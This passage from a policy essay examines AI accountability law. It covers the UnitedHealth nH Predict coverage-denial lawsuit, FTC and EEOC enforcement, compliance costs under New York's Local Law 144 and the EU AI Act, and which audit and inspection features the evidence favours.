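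The suit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the program is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

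If STAT's account is right, a staff target can turn a model's guidance into the actual decision. Neither a notice that UnitedHealth used nH Predict nor an audit comparing selection rates would have revealed the target. But a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

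But the process is slow. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their plans. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had allowed work with trial experts to continue until April 2027, and the court has since moved back some of the deadlines that fall before then. A patient who needs three more weeks of rehabilitation can't wait that long. The case so far is evidence that a lawsuit can force an insurer to disclose documents, but not that it makes the insurer treat patients differently.

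Federal agencies have done little to fill the gap. Most of the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases have concerned false claims about products, such as DoNotPay's promise of a "robot lawyer". But in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid said it had abandoned the system more than three years earlier.

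The same year, a tutoring company settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the EEOC had accused the company of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A fixed age limit is much easier to prove than a bias that appears only across thousands of scores. For that kind of bias, plaintiffs usually need the disparate-impact theory, which federal agencies no longer prioritise. The EEOC also withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, though the discrimination laws still apply, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). New York State, by contrast, wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. Existing law therefore has the same weakness as Local Law 144, because both depend on enforcement.

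### What compliance costs

Critics also object to the cost. In October 2026, New York City proposed requiring companies with automated customer service to offer a way to reach a person. The law professor Adam Levitin warned that compliance costs might raise prices, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. He also doubted that staff who must follow a script would solve customers' problems.

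Estimates of compliance costs vary widely depending on who makes them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that a smaller company could pay up to 400,000 euros, mostly to set up a quality management system. Both estimates were made before anyone had complied, and both covered far more than notices and audits.

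The burden also depends on the employer's size. An audit costing 20,000 dollars adds 400 dollars per hire for an employer that hires 50 people a year, and four dollars for one that hires 5,000. New York reduces this burden by letting employers pool their data if they use the same tool. But Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer may then post an audit containing little or none of its own data. It would be better for the vendor to pay for a thorough audit of the tool, and for each employer to provide only a short record of its own selection rates and cut-off scores.

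### Which features the evidence favours

The evidence is strongest on which tools the duties should cover. A duty should depend on what a tool does, such as ranking or rejecting applicants, rather than on how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Wright and colleagues recommend this approach, and Colorado's test of material influence is closer to it than New York's test is.

A second review of the same 32 companies found at least 17 potential problems where the first had found one, which is also a good reason to favour active inspection. Employers should have to file their audits with the regulator as well as post them, so that inspectors can see who hasn't filed and nobody can replace last year's results unnoticed.

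The case for a right to sue is weaker. It would help applicants whom a regulator ignores. New York's proposed POWER Act, which the mayor announced on 6 October 2026, would let individuals and nonprofit groups sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). But the UnitedHealth case hasn't yet shown that such suits change practice, and fear of being sued may be one reason employers hide their audits. Legislators could reduce that fear by following Connecticut and letting employers use honest testing in their defence.

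Nobody knows whether New York City's Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer, because nobody recorded selection rates before it began or knows which employers it covers. The city could estimate how many it covers by inspecting 100 employers chosen at random, including those that have posted no audit or notice. If 20 of them used a covered tool and only five of those had an audit, the other 15 would be breaking the law, and the city would have its first estimate of noncompliance.
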